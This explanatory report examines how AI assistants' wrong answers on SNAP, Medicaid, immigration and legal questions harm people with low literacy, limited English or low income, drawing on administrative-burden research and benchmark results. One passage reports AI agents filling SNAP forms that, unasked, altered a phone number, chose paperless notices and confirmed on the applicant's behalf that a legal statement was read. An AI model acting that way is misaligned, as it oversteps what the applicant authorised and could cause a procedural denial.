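# How AI assistant errors fall on people navigating welfare and legal systems

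## Administrative burden and how a wrong answer becomes a loss

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are conversational systems built on large language models. Some agencies and charities also run assistants for a single service. People ask them whether they qualify for a benefit, what to file in an immigration case and how to answer a lawsuit, and some of the answers are wrong. The harm depends on the answer, whether the person notices the mistake and whether anyone corrects it. There are reasons to expect both noticing and correcting mistakes to be harder for people who read with difficulty, speak little English or have little money. The best-developed account of those reasons comes from research on administrative burden, meaning the difficulties a person faces in dealing with the state.

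Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Kansas lives alone, works in a shop and receives SNAP, the US food assistance program that the federal government pays for and states or counties run. Her employer cuts her hours, and she asks an assistant whether she has to report it. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well models answer SNAP questions, uses a nearly identical query ("My hours got cut—do I need to report that?") to show how varied these questions are. Models averaged 56% on questions about reporting changes.

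The right answer depends on facts she may not think to mention. Under the Kansas Department for Children and Families' manual, most households have to report only three things between reviews: income rising above 130% of the poverty line, a large gambling win, and a drop below 20 hours of work a week by an adult who is subject to SNAP's time limit. If her hours go from 30 to 24, she doesn't have to report the change, but she may want to, since lower earnings usually mean a larger benefit. She probably does have to report a drop to 15. Louisiana's manual has the same rule for hours (*SNAP Introduction*, 2026).

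Her age matters too. The time limit used to apply up to age 54, but a July 2025 law extended it to 64, according to *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2026) from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP. Fox Business' *New SNAP work requirements take effect in more states under Trump-backed law* reports that people subject to the time limit must work, train or volunteer at least 80 hours a month, or they get only three months of benefits in three years. If an assistant relied on the old age range, it would tell her not to worry, and she would reasonably do nothing.

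### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

Public administration scholars divide administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sets out the scheme, and *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) briefly defines each cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a program exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the time, effort and money spent meeting the program's demands, such as forms, interviews and proof of income. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the feeling of losing control over one's own affairs.

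For the woman in Kansas, the learning cost is finding out that the age limit changed. Government material did not always make that easy. After the law passed, USDA's *Work Requirements* page carried a notice that guidance on the changes was still to come.

The first benefit expected of an AI assistant is a lower learning cost. Matt Webb works at AI Studio, a UK government team that explores AI agents for public services. In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, he goes further and imagines agents that take on all three costs for people. That may well happen, but a wrong answer only appears to lower the learning cost. The person stops looking, and the cost comes back later as an appeal, a debt or a second application.

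The same form also burdens some people more than others. Christensen and colleagues find mixed evidence at best for an argument economists have sometimes made, that hassle is a useful filter because the people who need a benefit most will put up with the most to get it. Two findings are hard to reconcile with that argument. When the Social Security Administration closed field offices, applications from eligible people fell, most of all among people with less education, relatively low incomes and moderately severe disabilities. In a study of cash assistance for poor families, people in deep poverty and with less schooling were more likely than others to lose benefits by failing to complete required steps.

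Christensen and colleagues' explanation is a catch-22. Scarcity, ill health and cognitive decline in old age all make people more likely to need the state's help, and also weaken the mental capacities needed to get it: planning, remembering, staying on task and checking one's work. People with less of these capacities miss more deadlines, make more errors and often don't catch them before finishing, so they may also be less likely to catch an assistant's errors. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about field offices because it applies findings from psychology to benefits offices, and the paper presents it as an expectation to be tested. The broader conclusion has more support. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) describes burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality.

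### What happened when millions of people had to do paperwork at once

The largest recent example of people losing benefits over paperwork did not involve chatbots. It happened in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. States kept nearly everyone on Medicaid enrolled during the COVID-19 emergency, then began checking eligibility again in spring 2023, a process officials called the "unwinding". GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a 2025 report by the auditing arm of Congress, lists 89.0 million completed checks through September 2024. States removed 26.8 million people, about 18.5 million of them (69%) for procedural reasons, meaning that the state had not received what it needed and closed the case without finding the person ineligible.

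Some of the 18.5 million no longer qualified and may not have bothered to reply. It is uncertain how many still qualified. GAO cites a federal estimate that 52% of the Latino people who lost coverage would still be eligible, compared with 40% of white non-Latino people, which suggests that many eligible people lost coverage and that their share differed between groups.

How much a state asked of people seems to have had a large effect on how many lost coverage. A state that already holds enough data on someone can renew them without asking for anything. North Carolina handled 99.5% of its renewals this way and removed 13% of the people it checked, while Texas handled 11% this way and removed 53%. The pattern is loose, though. Pennsylvania renewed fewer people automatically than Texas did but removed only 28%, and states also differ in whom they cover. Help with the forms may also have mattered.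 Among people who received care at home or in the community, 3% lost full coverage in 2023, compared with 18% of enrollees generally. Federal officials told GAO that these people are more likely to have someone help them with renewal, but also that their eligibility seldom changes, and it isn't clear from the figures how much each explains the difference.

The evidence on language is mixed. The California Health Care Foundation lists limited English as one factor that puts eligible Californians at higher risk of losing coverage. In New York, however, GAO found the highest removal rates among people who preferred to read French Creole, Nepali or Japanese (above 33%) and some of the lowest among those who preferred Arabic, Swahili or Somali (16% to 18%). These rates combine people who still qualified with people who did not, so they don't show how often eligible people in each group lost coverage.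 But they suggest that "does not read English" is too broad a category to predict much by itself.

Only about 14% of people who lost full Medicaid coverage between April and December 2023 had re-enrolled by the following March. Some of the others had found different insurance or no longer qualified, so 14% is not the share of mistakes that were corrected. People who have both Medicare and Medicaid are a better guide, because most are older or disabled and live on fixed incomes that rarely rise enough to disqualify them. Nearly one in seven of them lost Medicaid for at least a month, according to the Institute for Health Policy Innovation's *Medicaid unwinding's effects on dual-eligible individuals, mapped*, which summarizes a University of Michigan study. Fewer than a third of those people regained it within six months.

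Official statistics can miss nearly all of these losses. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out that SNAP's published error rate leaves out eligible households that a state wrongly turns away, including those that fail on paperwork. The rate would therefore not count a family that lost its food assistance because a chatbot gave it the wrong date. There will soon be more chances for such mistakes, since SNAP and Medicaid will both introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

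### Literacy, English, digital skill, legal knowledge and income

Writing about "vulnerable users" often conflates five characteristics that don't always go together. Literacy is the ability to find, understand and use written information. English proficiency is separate, since an accountant from Bogotá may read Spanish very well but barely be able to read a benefits notice in English. Digital skill includes tasks such as uploading a payslip from a phone. Legal knowledge includes knowing that a court summons has a deadline, and many graduates lack it. Income determines how long a person can wait for a mistake to be fixed, but doesn't directly affect whether they can read an official letter.

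The standard source on literacy is the Program for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), an international survey that gives adults actual tasks to do. In 2023, 28% of US adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, up from 19% in 2017, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. In numeracy the share was 34%. A person at Level 1 can find information on a page but can handle only simple, single-step questions, according to a note on the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' chart of low literacy among working-age Americans. The Kansas reporting rule requires several steps: working out which category you are in, averaging your hours over a month, and comparing the result with 20 hours.

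Most US adults with low literacy are native English speakers (69%), were born in the country (67%) and have jobs (59%), according to the University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025), which analyzes the same survey. Some 21% have a qualification beyond secondary school. Non-native speakers are still overrepresented, as the Hamburg figures imply that about half of them score at Level 1 or below, compared with a little over a fifth of native speakers. But the US survey tests literacy only in English, as USAFacts' *Which states have the highest and lowest adult literacy rates?* notes, so it can classify people who read well in another language as having low literacy.

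The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Translation would help the accountant but not a native speaker who cannot follow a three-part rule. Plainer wording might help both of them, but neither measure gives people the savings they would need to get through two months without benefits.

### Four kinds of error

Wrongful discouragement means telling an eligible person that they do not qualify or have no case. In *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, Propel, a company that makes an app for SNAP recipients, asked a range of models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can be eligible for SNAP. The answer depends on the state and the household, and a flat "no" would turn away people who qualify. Those people would never apply, so no agency would open a file and no caseworker or judge would have a decision to correct.

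An assistant can also wrongly encourage people, by telling them that they qualify when they do not, that they need not report a change when they must, or that they should file an application that will damage their immigration case. Agencies often discover these mistakes eventually, but the discovery can itself cause harm, because it leads to a demand for repayment or a refusal on the person's record.

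A case can also fail because of a missed step or deadline, even when the advice about eligibility was right. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a small trial in which staff asked two AI agents, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, to fill in online applications in California and Florida without submitting them. The phone number staff supplied had one digit too many. Both agents cut it to ten digits, although Claude had spotted the problem. Both also chose paperless notices without asking, and ticked a box confirming that the applicant had read a legal statement. Propel describes the trial as an exploratory test, not a proper evaluation. But SNAP requires an interview, so if the caseworker calls a number that does not work, an eligible person could get a procedural denial.

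The fourth kind of error is invented authority, in which the assistant cites a court decision, quotation, rule or form that does not exist. Of the four, it is the most specific to language models. A person without a lawyer may have no practical way to check the citation, while the opposing lawyer and the judge have several ways to do so.

### From error to loss

A simple piece of accounting connects the assistant's accuracy to what people lose:

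expected loss per question = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × (1 − correction rate) × size of loss

The error rate is the share of consequential questions to which the assistant gives a wrong or dangerously incomplete answer. The catch rate is the share of those answers that the user or a helper recognizes as wrong before acting on them. Acting includes doing nothing because the assistant said nothing was needed. The correction rate is the share of uncaught errors that an agency, court or adviser later corrects.

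Here is an example with invented numbers. Two groups each ask the same assistant 1,000 questions, and it is wrong 20% of the time for both. People in Group A read easily and know someone they can ask, but people in Group B do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Caught before acting | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Acted on | 80 | 140 |
| Corrected later | 40 (50%) | 35 (25%) |
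| Left uncorrected | 40 | 105 |

The assistant treats the two groups identically, but Group B ends up with more than two and a half times as many uncorrected mistakes, a disparity that an audit measuring only accuracy would miss.

If a better model halved the error rate for everyone, both totals would halve, so fewer people would suffer, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. The assistant's error rate for Group B would have to fall from 20% to below 8% to bring that group's total down to 40 through accuracy alone. Giving Group B the same catch rate as Group A would cut its total from 105 to 60. Giving it the same correction rate instead would cut it to 70.

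The formula treats a mistake as either corrected or not, so it misses harm that a later correction can't undo, such as an eviction in the second month of a three-month wait for a benefit to be restored. It also works better for one kind of error at a time, because the correction rate is presumably close to zero for wrongful discouragement but not for overpayments. The size of the loss is not really constant either, since losing $200 is only an annoyance for some households but takes the week's food money from others.

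It also measures only gross harm. Net harm depends on what people would have done without the assistant, and taking that into account can reverse the comparison between the groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people in Group A would otherwise have asked an adviser who is wrong 5% of the time, while people in Group B would have guessed and been wrong 40% of the time. With the same catch and correction rates as before, Group A would have 10 uncorrected mistakes without the assistant and 40 with it, while Group B would have 210 without it and 105 with it. Group B still bears more of the assistant's errors, but it is better off with the assistant and Group A is worse off.

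Whether this holds in practice depends on what other help people can get, and Vals AI notes that waits on state benefit phone lines routinely exceed an hour. But guessing can be better than asking an assistant. Someone who would have applied on a hunch and received the benefit is worse off if an assistant wrongly tells them they don't qualify and they never apply.

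## Who uses AI assistants for these problems, and what other help they have

Americans with lower incomes are less likely to use chatbots than richer Americans, but many still do. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 41% of people with lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 49% of those with middle incomes and 66% of those with upper incomes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Lower income meant less than about $51,900 a year for a household of three.

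The gap by education looks wider still. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* summarizes Census Bureau data from June 2025. Among people who had not finished high school, 29.6% reported that someone in their household had recently used AI, compared with 74.9% of people with a bachelor's degree. Household figures can overstate a person's own use, since a mother counts even if only her son uses ChatGPT, for his homework. But he may also be the one who types in her question about food assistance. In the Phoenix Center's regression on the same data, use rises strongly with education and income and falls strongly with age.

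Neither survey shows how many people ask about benefits, immigration or the law. Pew asked about uses such as medical advice, news and emotional support, but had no category for legal or government problems. The best evidence on legal questions comes from a British survey of 3,287 people, which the charity JUSTICE ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, in December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and employed. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so they missed people who are not online.

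Some figures are much higher. *Survey* (Hollenbeck, 2026), a post for the transcription company Rev, reports that 65% of Americans have turned to a chatbot for legal help. That is hard to believe, because Pew found a month later that only 49% of American adults use chatbots at all.

There seems to be no published breakdown of AI use for legal, benefits or immigration questions by income, education or English proficiency. Surveys of trust don't measure use. Stacker's *AI trust gap* reports that 42% of Americans trust AI to help them prepare questions for a lawyer, but not how many have used it for that. Data on language are the most lacking. Pew interviewed people only in English and Spanish, and its figures for Asian Americans cover only those who speak English.

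Poorer people are less likely to use a chatbot but have far more reason to ask one about SNAP or an eviction, so it is uncertain which income group gets more wrong answers in total.

### Where people meet assistants

ChatGPT is the most widely used general chatbot, used by 44% of US adults in the Pew survey, and about a quarter use Gemini. More people, 60%, read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one. Since 51% of adults don't use chatbots, at least one adult in ten must read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Someone who searches for the SNAP income limit may get an AI answer without asking for one, and may mistake it for the agency's own text.

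Assistants run by the agencies are less common. Researchers at Rutgers University checked the SNAP websites of all 50 states and six territories. According to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, 11 of the 56 sites had a chatbot, four of those chatbots supported Spanish, and only Montana's could screen people for eligibility. Kansas had one of the four, so the woman there could have used it in Spanish.

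Some of the chatbots counted as working in Spanish did not work well. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (2024) reports that some could not tell "when" from "how" in a Spanish question, so they picked out the word "SNAP" and linked to pages in English. One did not recognize "SNAP" at all. This sounds more like keyword matching than a large language model, so the audit is weak evidence about how current models handle Spanish. The counts are also at least two years old, though state chatbot services may not have changed much since. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (2026) notes that New Jersey's SNAP site still has no chatbot, and Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) finds that most states are still early in adopting AI. Most people who ask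 an AI system about SNAP are probably using a general chatbot or a search engine.

Some agencies have chatbots, which mostly answer routine questions. *Researchers Examine How AI Chatbots Are Shaping Government Operations* (Parker, 2026) describes interviews with officials from 22 state agencies, which generally ran chatbots alongside phone and email. Some of these agencies saw fewer calls, while others saw people move from one channel to another. US federal agencies have had assistants for years, including the immigration service's "Emma", which is mentioned in *Automated legal guidance at federal agencies*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States. The British government launched GOV.UK Chat in May 2026.

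An agency's assistant can mislead people without giving a wrong answer. New York has an assistant called Wanda for WIC, a program that provides food for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* reports that nearly half the people who used Wanda believed they were starting an application. Anyone who left still believing that would have waited for a decision without having applied.

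### The other help available

When SNAP money doesn't arrive, most people call the agency or go to its office. The phone lines are often slow, and caseworkers make mistakes too. Free advice services are an alternative, particularly in Britain. But AdviceUK (2026), a network of such services that was lobbying against cuts to disability benefits, warned that the cuts could push its members "beyond breaking point".

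Legal help is scarcer. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) is a nonprofit through which Congress funds civil legal aid for people with low incomes. In its *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*, LSC estimates that the organizations it funds turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year, for lack of resources. Of the 3.7 million people who seek help, 1.1 million get all the help they need and 800,000 get some, according to The Indiana Citizen.

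Even people who get "all the help they need" rarely have a lawyer who takes the case from start to finish. Only 29% of those helped get full representation, which works out at about 550,000 people, or 15% of everyone who applied. The others get advice or a brief service, such as help with a letter, and an AI assistant could plausibly do some of that work.

LSC's more dramatic figure is that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their civil legal problems. LASP's *Federal funding update* attributes this figure to a 2022 report. It includes people who never looked for a lawyer. All these numbers support a request for more money, but the shortage is real and may get worse. In April 2026 the White House proposed closing LSC, and a House subcommittee proposed cutting its budget by more than half. Law360's *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut* reports that legal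 aid groups have also lost over $112 million from other funders since 2023, more than 30% of their income from those funders.

LSC's figures are of little use for understanding immigration, because federal rules bar the groups it funds from representing most people without legal status. The government also generally doesn't pay for a lawyer for someone facing deportation. Some people turn to unlicensed advisers. In much of Latin America a *notario público* is a highly trained lawyer, while an American notary public mainly witnesses signatures, and some notaries exploit the confusion to sell immigration advice they have no right to give. An AI assistant might well be cheaper and more accurate than these notaries, although nobody seems to have compared them.

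People who pay for a lawyer sometimes still need other help. In a 2025 British survey, more than a third of immigration clients did part of the legal work themselves, according to Today's Wills and Probate's *LSCP urges regulators to act on unbundling*. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that about 32% of adults with a legal problem in England and Wales get no professional support.

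People can instead read the official website for free, but many can't make much use of it. Propel's *Voice by default* cites a 2019 study in which only 37% of adults eligible for SNAP had the health literacy to use standard nutrition program materials. Assistants have an advantage here because people can ask them to put the same thing in simpler words. Several people in the JUSTICE study did this, including one who pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Agencies can also build simpler wording into an assistant. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* describes a bilingual prototype that keeps to eighth-grade vocabulary. Simpler wording makes both correct and wrong answers easier to follow.

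### Who gets the better assistant

People who use AI assistants may be using quite different systems. The main general chatbots have free versions, but subscribers typically get stronger models or more use of them. A monthly subscription is a much larger expense for someone living on SNAP than for a lawyer. Pew's report covers which brands people use but not whether they pay, so the size of this gap is unknown.

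Paying for a better model could widen the gap between the groups considerably. In the earlier example, both groups used an assistant that was wrong 20% of the time. If Group A paid for a model that was wrong only 10% of the time, its uncorrected mistakes would fall from 40 to 20, while Group B's would stay at 105. Group B would then have more than 5 times as many uncorrected mistakes as Group A, up from about 2.6 times. This advantage may not last, since companies tend to move better models into their free versions over time, but that would come too late for someone with a court date next week.

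Others lack the devices or online accounts they need to use an assistant or act on its advice. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports that 1.6 million British adults have no phone, tablet or laptop, and that 1.9 million households struggle to afford a mobile contract. Guarino's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* reports that a quarter of the people who use Propel's app have no account on their state's benefits website. They can check a balance on a phone, but they would have to set up an account before they could follow an assistant's advice to upload a payslip to the state's site.

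General models may handle languages other than English better than the agencies do. Guarino describes a person who switched to Haitian Creole mid-chat, and the model continued in Creole although nobody at Propel had planned for it. By contrast, a state chatbot can't recognize "SNAP" in a Spanish sentence. But advice in fluent Creole can still be wrong, and a Propel employee who reads only English could not easily check it.

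### Is an imperfect assistant better than nothing?

The argument that an AI assistant is better than nothing is strongest for people whom legal aid has turned away or who would otherwise give up waiting on the phone, and it has some experimental support. In spring 2025, Propel tested an AI chat with about 1,000 SNAP recipients whose monthly deposit had not arrived. Many people reapply at once, which restarts a 30-day clock, even though sending in a late form might have restored their benefits sooner. The chat helped recipients find the cause and pointed them to the right fix. Of those offered help, 53% used it. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, they got their next deposit somewhat sooner and were more likely to have benefits restored the same month.

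This is good evidence that such help can work, but it does not show that asking ChatGPT is better than nothing. Propel gave its model a detailed written guide, watched the conversations and had staff take over when the model got stuck. Guarino calls the gains "modest but meaningful" and gives no effect sizes. Propel also tested an ordinary multi-step web form in California, without a chatbot, and it improved the same two outcomes. Much of the benefit may have come from telling people promptly that something was wrong and what to do about it.

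The main argument against comparing AI assistants with no help at all is that people often have an alternative. Some would have reached a good adviser, and the assistant may stop them from going or from listening when they get there. Advisers at Citizens Advice report that some clients don't believe them when a chatbot disagrees, and that some have been harmed by acting on bad AI advice. The Legal Services Board points out that someone who replaces a solicitor with a chatbot may also lose protection, because a solicitor's clients have an established way to complain.

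The JUSTICE survey offers some support to each side. Only 6% of chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users averaged 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, and were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, which suggests they were adding AI to other help. But they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Using a chatbot may have discouraged them from consulting one, or they may have used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a solicitor. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

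Displacement could also affect people who never use AI. Tax Adviser (2026) describes GOV.UK Chat as part of a plan to reduce demand on government helplines. If enough people get their answers online, callers will wait less. But if the government cuts helpline staff in advance and demand doesn't fall, the people left waiting will disproportionately be those without a device or the confidence to use a chatbot.

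Very little research can settle how AI errors affect people navigating welfare and legal systems. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happened to people whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with AI in the British justice system. Asking people whether AI has harmed them is a poor substitute. In a July 2026 poll for Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 23% of the British adults who had turned to AI for advice said that wrong advice had caused them a real problem. The poll covered advice of every kind, and it would miss the most serious benefits errors, because someone whom a chatbot wrongly persuaded not to apply for benefits has no reason to report a problem.

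Experiments could give better evidence. To test whether an assistant is better than no help, legal aid offices could offer one to half of the people they already turn away, chosen at random, and compare the two halves in court records a year later. Testing whether assistants displace advisers requires people who could have reached an adviser. A helpline could send a random share of its callers to an assistant first, then record whether they still spoke to a person and how their cases turned out. In both experiments, a further group should get a plain guide or web form, given what happened in California.

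The samples would have to be much larger than Propel's. A study would need roughly 1,600 people with the assistant and 1,600 without it to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who get their benefits back. To test whether the assistant also helps people who read poorly or speak little English, the study would need about 3,200 more people from each of those groups.

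## How often assistants are wrong about benefits, immigration and legal rights

The best AI models still miss a sizable part of what experts want in an answer about benefits. On the most detailed test of SNAP questions, the top model met 76.93% of the experts' criteria in October 2026, five or six percentage points more than the best model met in June. This score doesn't measure what share of people get good advice, and no published test seems to measure that.

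Few tests cover government questions. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for the German public sector, lists three others: one on UK public health guidance, one on Chinese government affairs, and CitizenQuery-UK, on British public services in general. It also cites a review that found no benchmark meeting public-sector requirements. For SNAP, the main test is Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench.

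### How Public Benefits Bench works

Vals AI wrote 459 scenarios about SNAP, covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background facts, such as the size of the bonus. SNAP policy experts checked the criteria for a good answer, about seven per scenario and 2,931 in all. A model's score is the share of criteria it meets on 230 random scenarios. One AI model plays the client and supplies the background facts when the tested model asks. Another grades the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the criteria both graded.

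Vals AI ran the models in four ways, with and without web search, and with and without a chance to ask follow-up questions. Its two published versions of the results differ more than one would expect.

| Average score | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no web search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| One answer, with web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no web search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
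| Conversation and web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

In the revised version, conversation adds about 24.5 points and web search about 4.5, so Vals AI concludes that conversation helps far more. In the first version, each added about 7 points. Both versions use the same questions. The first includes one extra model, but leaving it out changes the averages by less than two points, so most of the difference must come from how Vals AI ran or graded the models.

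In both versions, models do best with both aids, and their scores with both are nearly the same. The results differ for people who read only the first answer. With web search on, those people would get about half of what the experts wanted according to the first version, and a third according to the revised one. Some of these low scores may come from models that replied with a question instead of an answer, which is often the right thing to do.

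Models released since June have done better. On October 12, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and Wonder Full with 73.75%. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page still showed Claude Opus 5 on top in November. Propel has also seen large gains over time on its single question about having $10,000 in the bank. But newer versions are not always better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

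The top scores also require more time and money than most people's chatbots will use. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes and cost $3.95 per scenario. The best model that took less than four minutes, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 65%. Cost is less of an obstacle than time. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 69% for 8 cents a scenario, but it took 37 minutes. A free chatbot on a phone probably performs closer to the middle of the table, at about 63%, than to the top.

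### What a score of 77% means

A score of 77% means that answers met 77% of the criteria, so it doesn't show what share of answers are wrong. With seven criteria per answer, answers missed an average of about 1.6 each. That would be the average if 23% of answers missed every criterion and the rest were complete, or if every answer missed one or two. Vals AI overlooked this distinction in the first version, where it took a top score of 71.7% to mean that people "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time".

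Some criteria also matter more than others. Vals AI has published one full conversation, about how long leftover SNAP money stays on the payment card after a person in Missouri stops being eligible. Under federal rules, states must remove unused money after 274 days, about nine months, but can choose when the count starts. In some states any purchase restarts the count, while in others, including Missouri, each monthly deposit expires 274 days after it arrives, however often the person uses the card.

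The model explained both rules correctly but couldn't determine which one Missouri uses, partly because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. It disclosed this and advised the client to plan for the stricter rule. It calculated that a deposit from May 10, 2026 would expire on February 8, 2027, and suggested spending everything by the end of January.

The answer met three of the five criteria and scored 60%. The two it missed were probably Missouri's actual rule and a warning that large balances are at risk of theft. Anyone who followed the advice would have lost nothing. An answer that confidently gave the wrong rule could also have scored 60%, but someone who relied on it and bought only a few groceries each month to keep the account active would have lost whatever remained of the oldest deposits.

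The score doesn't reflect how hard an answer is to read, either. The model's two replies ran to well over a thousand words, with tables and citations of federal regulations. The AI client condensed them into one accurate paragraph, which many adults with low literacy probably couldn't do.

Vals AI concludes that general-purpose AI is not yet a reliable source of information about SNAP. That seems right if "reliable" means that people can act on an answer without checking it. But Vals AI did not put the same questions to caseworkers or helpline staff, so the benchmark can't show whether people would do better to ask them instead. A caseworker who gave the right expiry date but forgot to mention theft would also lose a point.

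### Where models do worst on SNAP

Vals AI's experts found that models struggle with local procedure, recent changes in the law, and questions where several rules interact. The scores support some of these findings better than others.

Questions about local procedure are difficult because the answers often aren't online. How to replace a lost card or rebook a missed interview can depend on the office, and the experts report that every model falls short on such questions. This weakness is barely visible in the average scores, though. Models scored 60.3% on the 20 questions about benefit cards and 59.9% on the 9 about interviews, both slightly above their overall average. The median score was only a little lower where counties or districts run SNAP (57.9%) than where the state does (59.9%).

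Models had mixed results on recent law. The July 2025 law that raised the age limit that applied to the woman in Kansas also changed which immigrants can get SNAP. Models did fairly well on exceptions to the work requirements, perhaps because people have written so much about them, but worse on immigrant eligibility. They averaged 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status, but there were only six questions, so replacing one that models mostly fail with one they mostly pass could raise the average by ten points.

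The immigration result still matters for who is hurt most, because people who speak little English are more likely than others to need an answer about immigrant eligibility. An assistant could treat everyone the same on every topic and still be wrong more often for immigrants, because they ask more about the topics it handles badly. A comparison that gave every group the same questions would not detect this.

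Models also score lower when several rules interact, such as those on who counts as part of the household, which deductions apply and what the state's income limit is. Models averaged 55.1% on household composition (22 questions) and 54.8% on income (43 questions).

Vals AI argues that topic predicts difficulty far better than the stage of a case, but much of the spread between topics may be chance. Vals AI bases its claim on topic averages that run from 41.2% for denials to 86.1% for certification periods, the time for which a household is approved. The denials average comes from only three questions and the certification average from two, while the four topics with at least 20 questions all fall between 54.8% and 60.3%. It would be useful to know whether models really do so badly on denials, since people who ask about them have already lost something and may have a deadline to appeal.

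### British public services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest British test, CitizenQuery-UK, which is based on 2,781 pages of the government website GOV.UK. The researchers used a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to generate questions and reference answers from these pages for imaginary people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. They had it imitate posts from online forums such as Reddit so that the questions would sound natural. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from benefits to immigration. The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on 500.

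To score a tested model's answer, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, splits it into separate claims and splits the reference answer into separate facts. It then checks whether the reference supports each claim. The final score, F1@K, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts in the reference, and is capped at 1.

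Suppose that the reference contains 8 facts, and that an assistant makes 10 claims, of which 6 are supported:

- precision = 6/10 = 0.60
- recall = 6/8 = 0.75
- F1@K = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

An assistant can lose points by adding unsupported claims or by making too few supported ones, but the formula doesn't check whether the supported claims cover every fact. An assistant that made eight supported claims by splitting one fact in two would still get a perfect score if it left out the deadline, which may be the only fact that matters to someone claiming a benefit.

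Here are the results for five of the models, without web search or example answers. The last column is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the reference.

| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
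| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

The typical answer is good, and the spread is more worrying than the average. ChatGPT 5.2 has the highest median of the five, but its mean is much lower. If six answers in seven scored 0.95 and the seventh scored zero, the mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same as ChatGPT 5.2's. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but a user of such a system would mostly get good answers and could easily come to trust it before getting a very bad one.

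The models almost never declined to answer. Their abstention rates ranged from zero to 1.37%, and all but the highest were so low that errors by the software that detects abstention could account for much of them. When the researchers showed the models three sample answers, most became less wordy, and most of those also scored lower. The Open Data Institute, where some of the researchers work, takes this as a sign that making models more concise makes them less accurate. That would be a problem for people who need short answers. But the researchers gave the models examples instead of simply asking them to be brief, so the examples themselves may have caused the drop.

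The exact scores may be unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it gave its own answers 0.84, more than any of the ChatGPT models got. Claude 4.5 Haiku's mean score is also doubtful, because it implies that the judge accepted at least 77% of the claims in its long answers. If a reference contained ten facts, a typical answer would contain about 27 claims, and the judge would have accepted around 20 of them. Either the answers were very repetitive or the judge was lenient. However, Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgments and found only minor differences.

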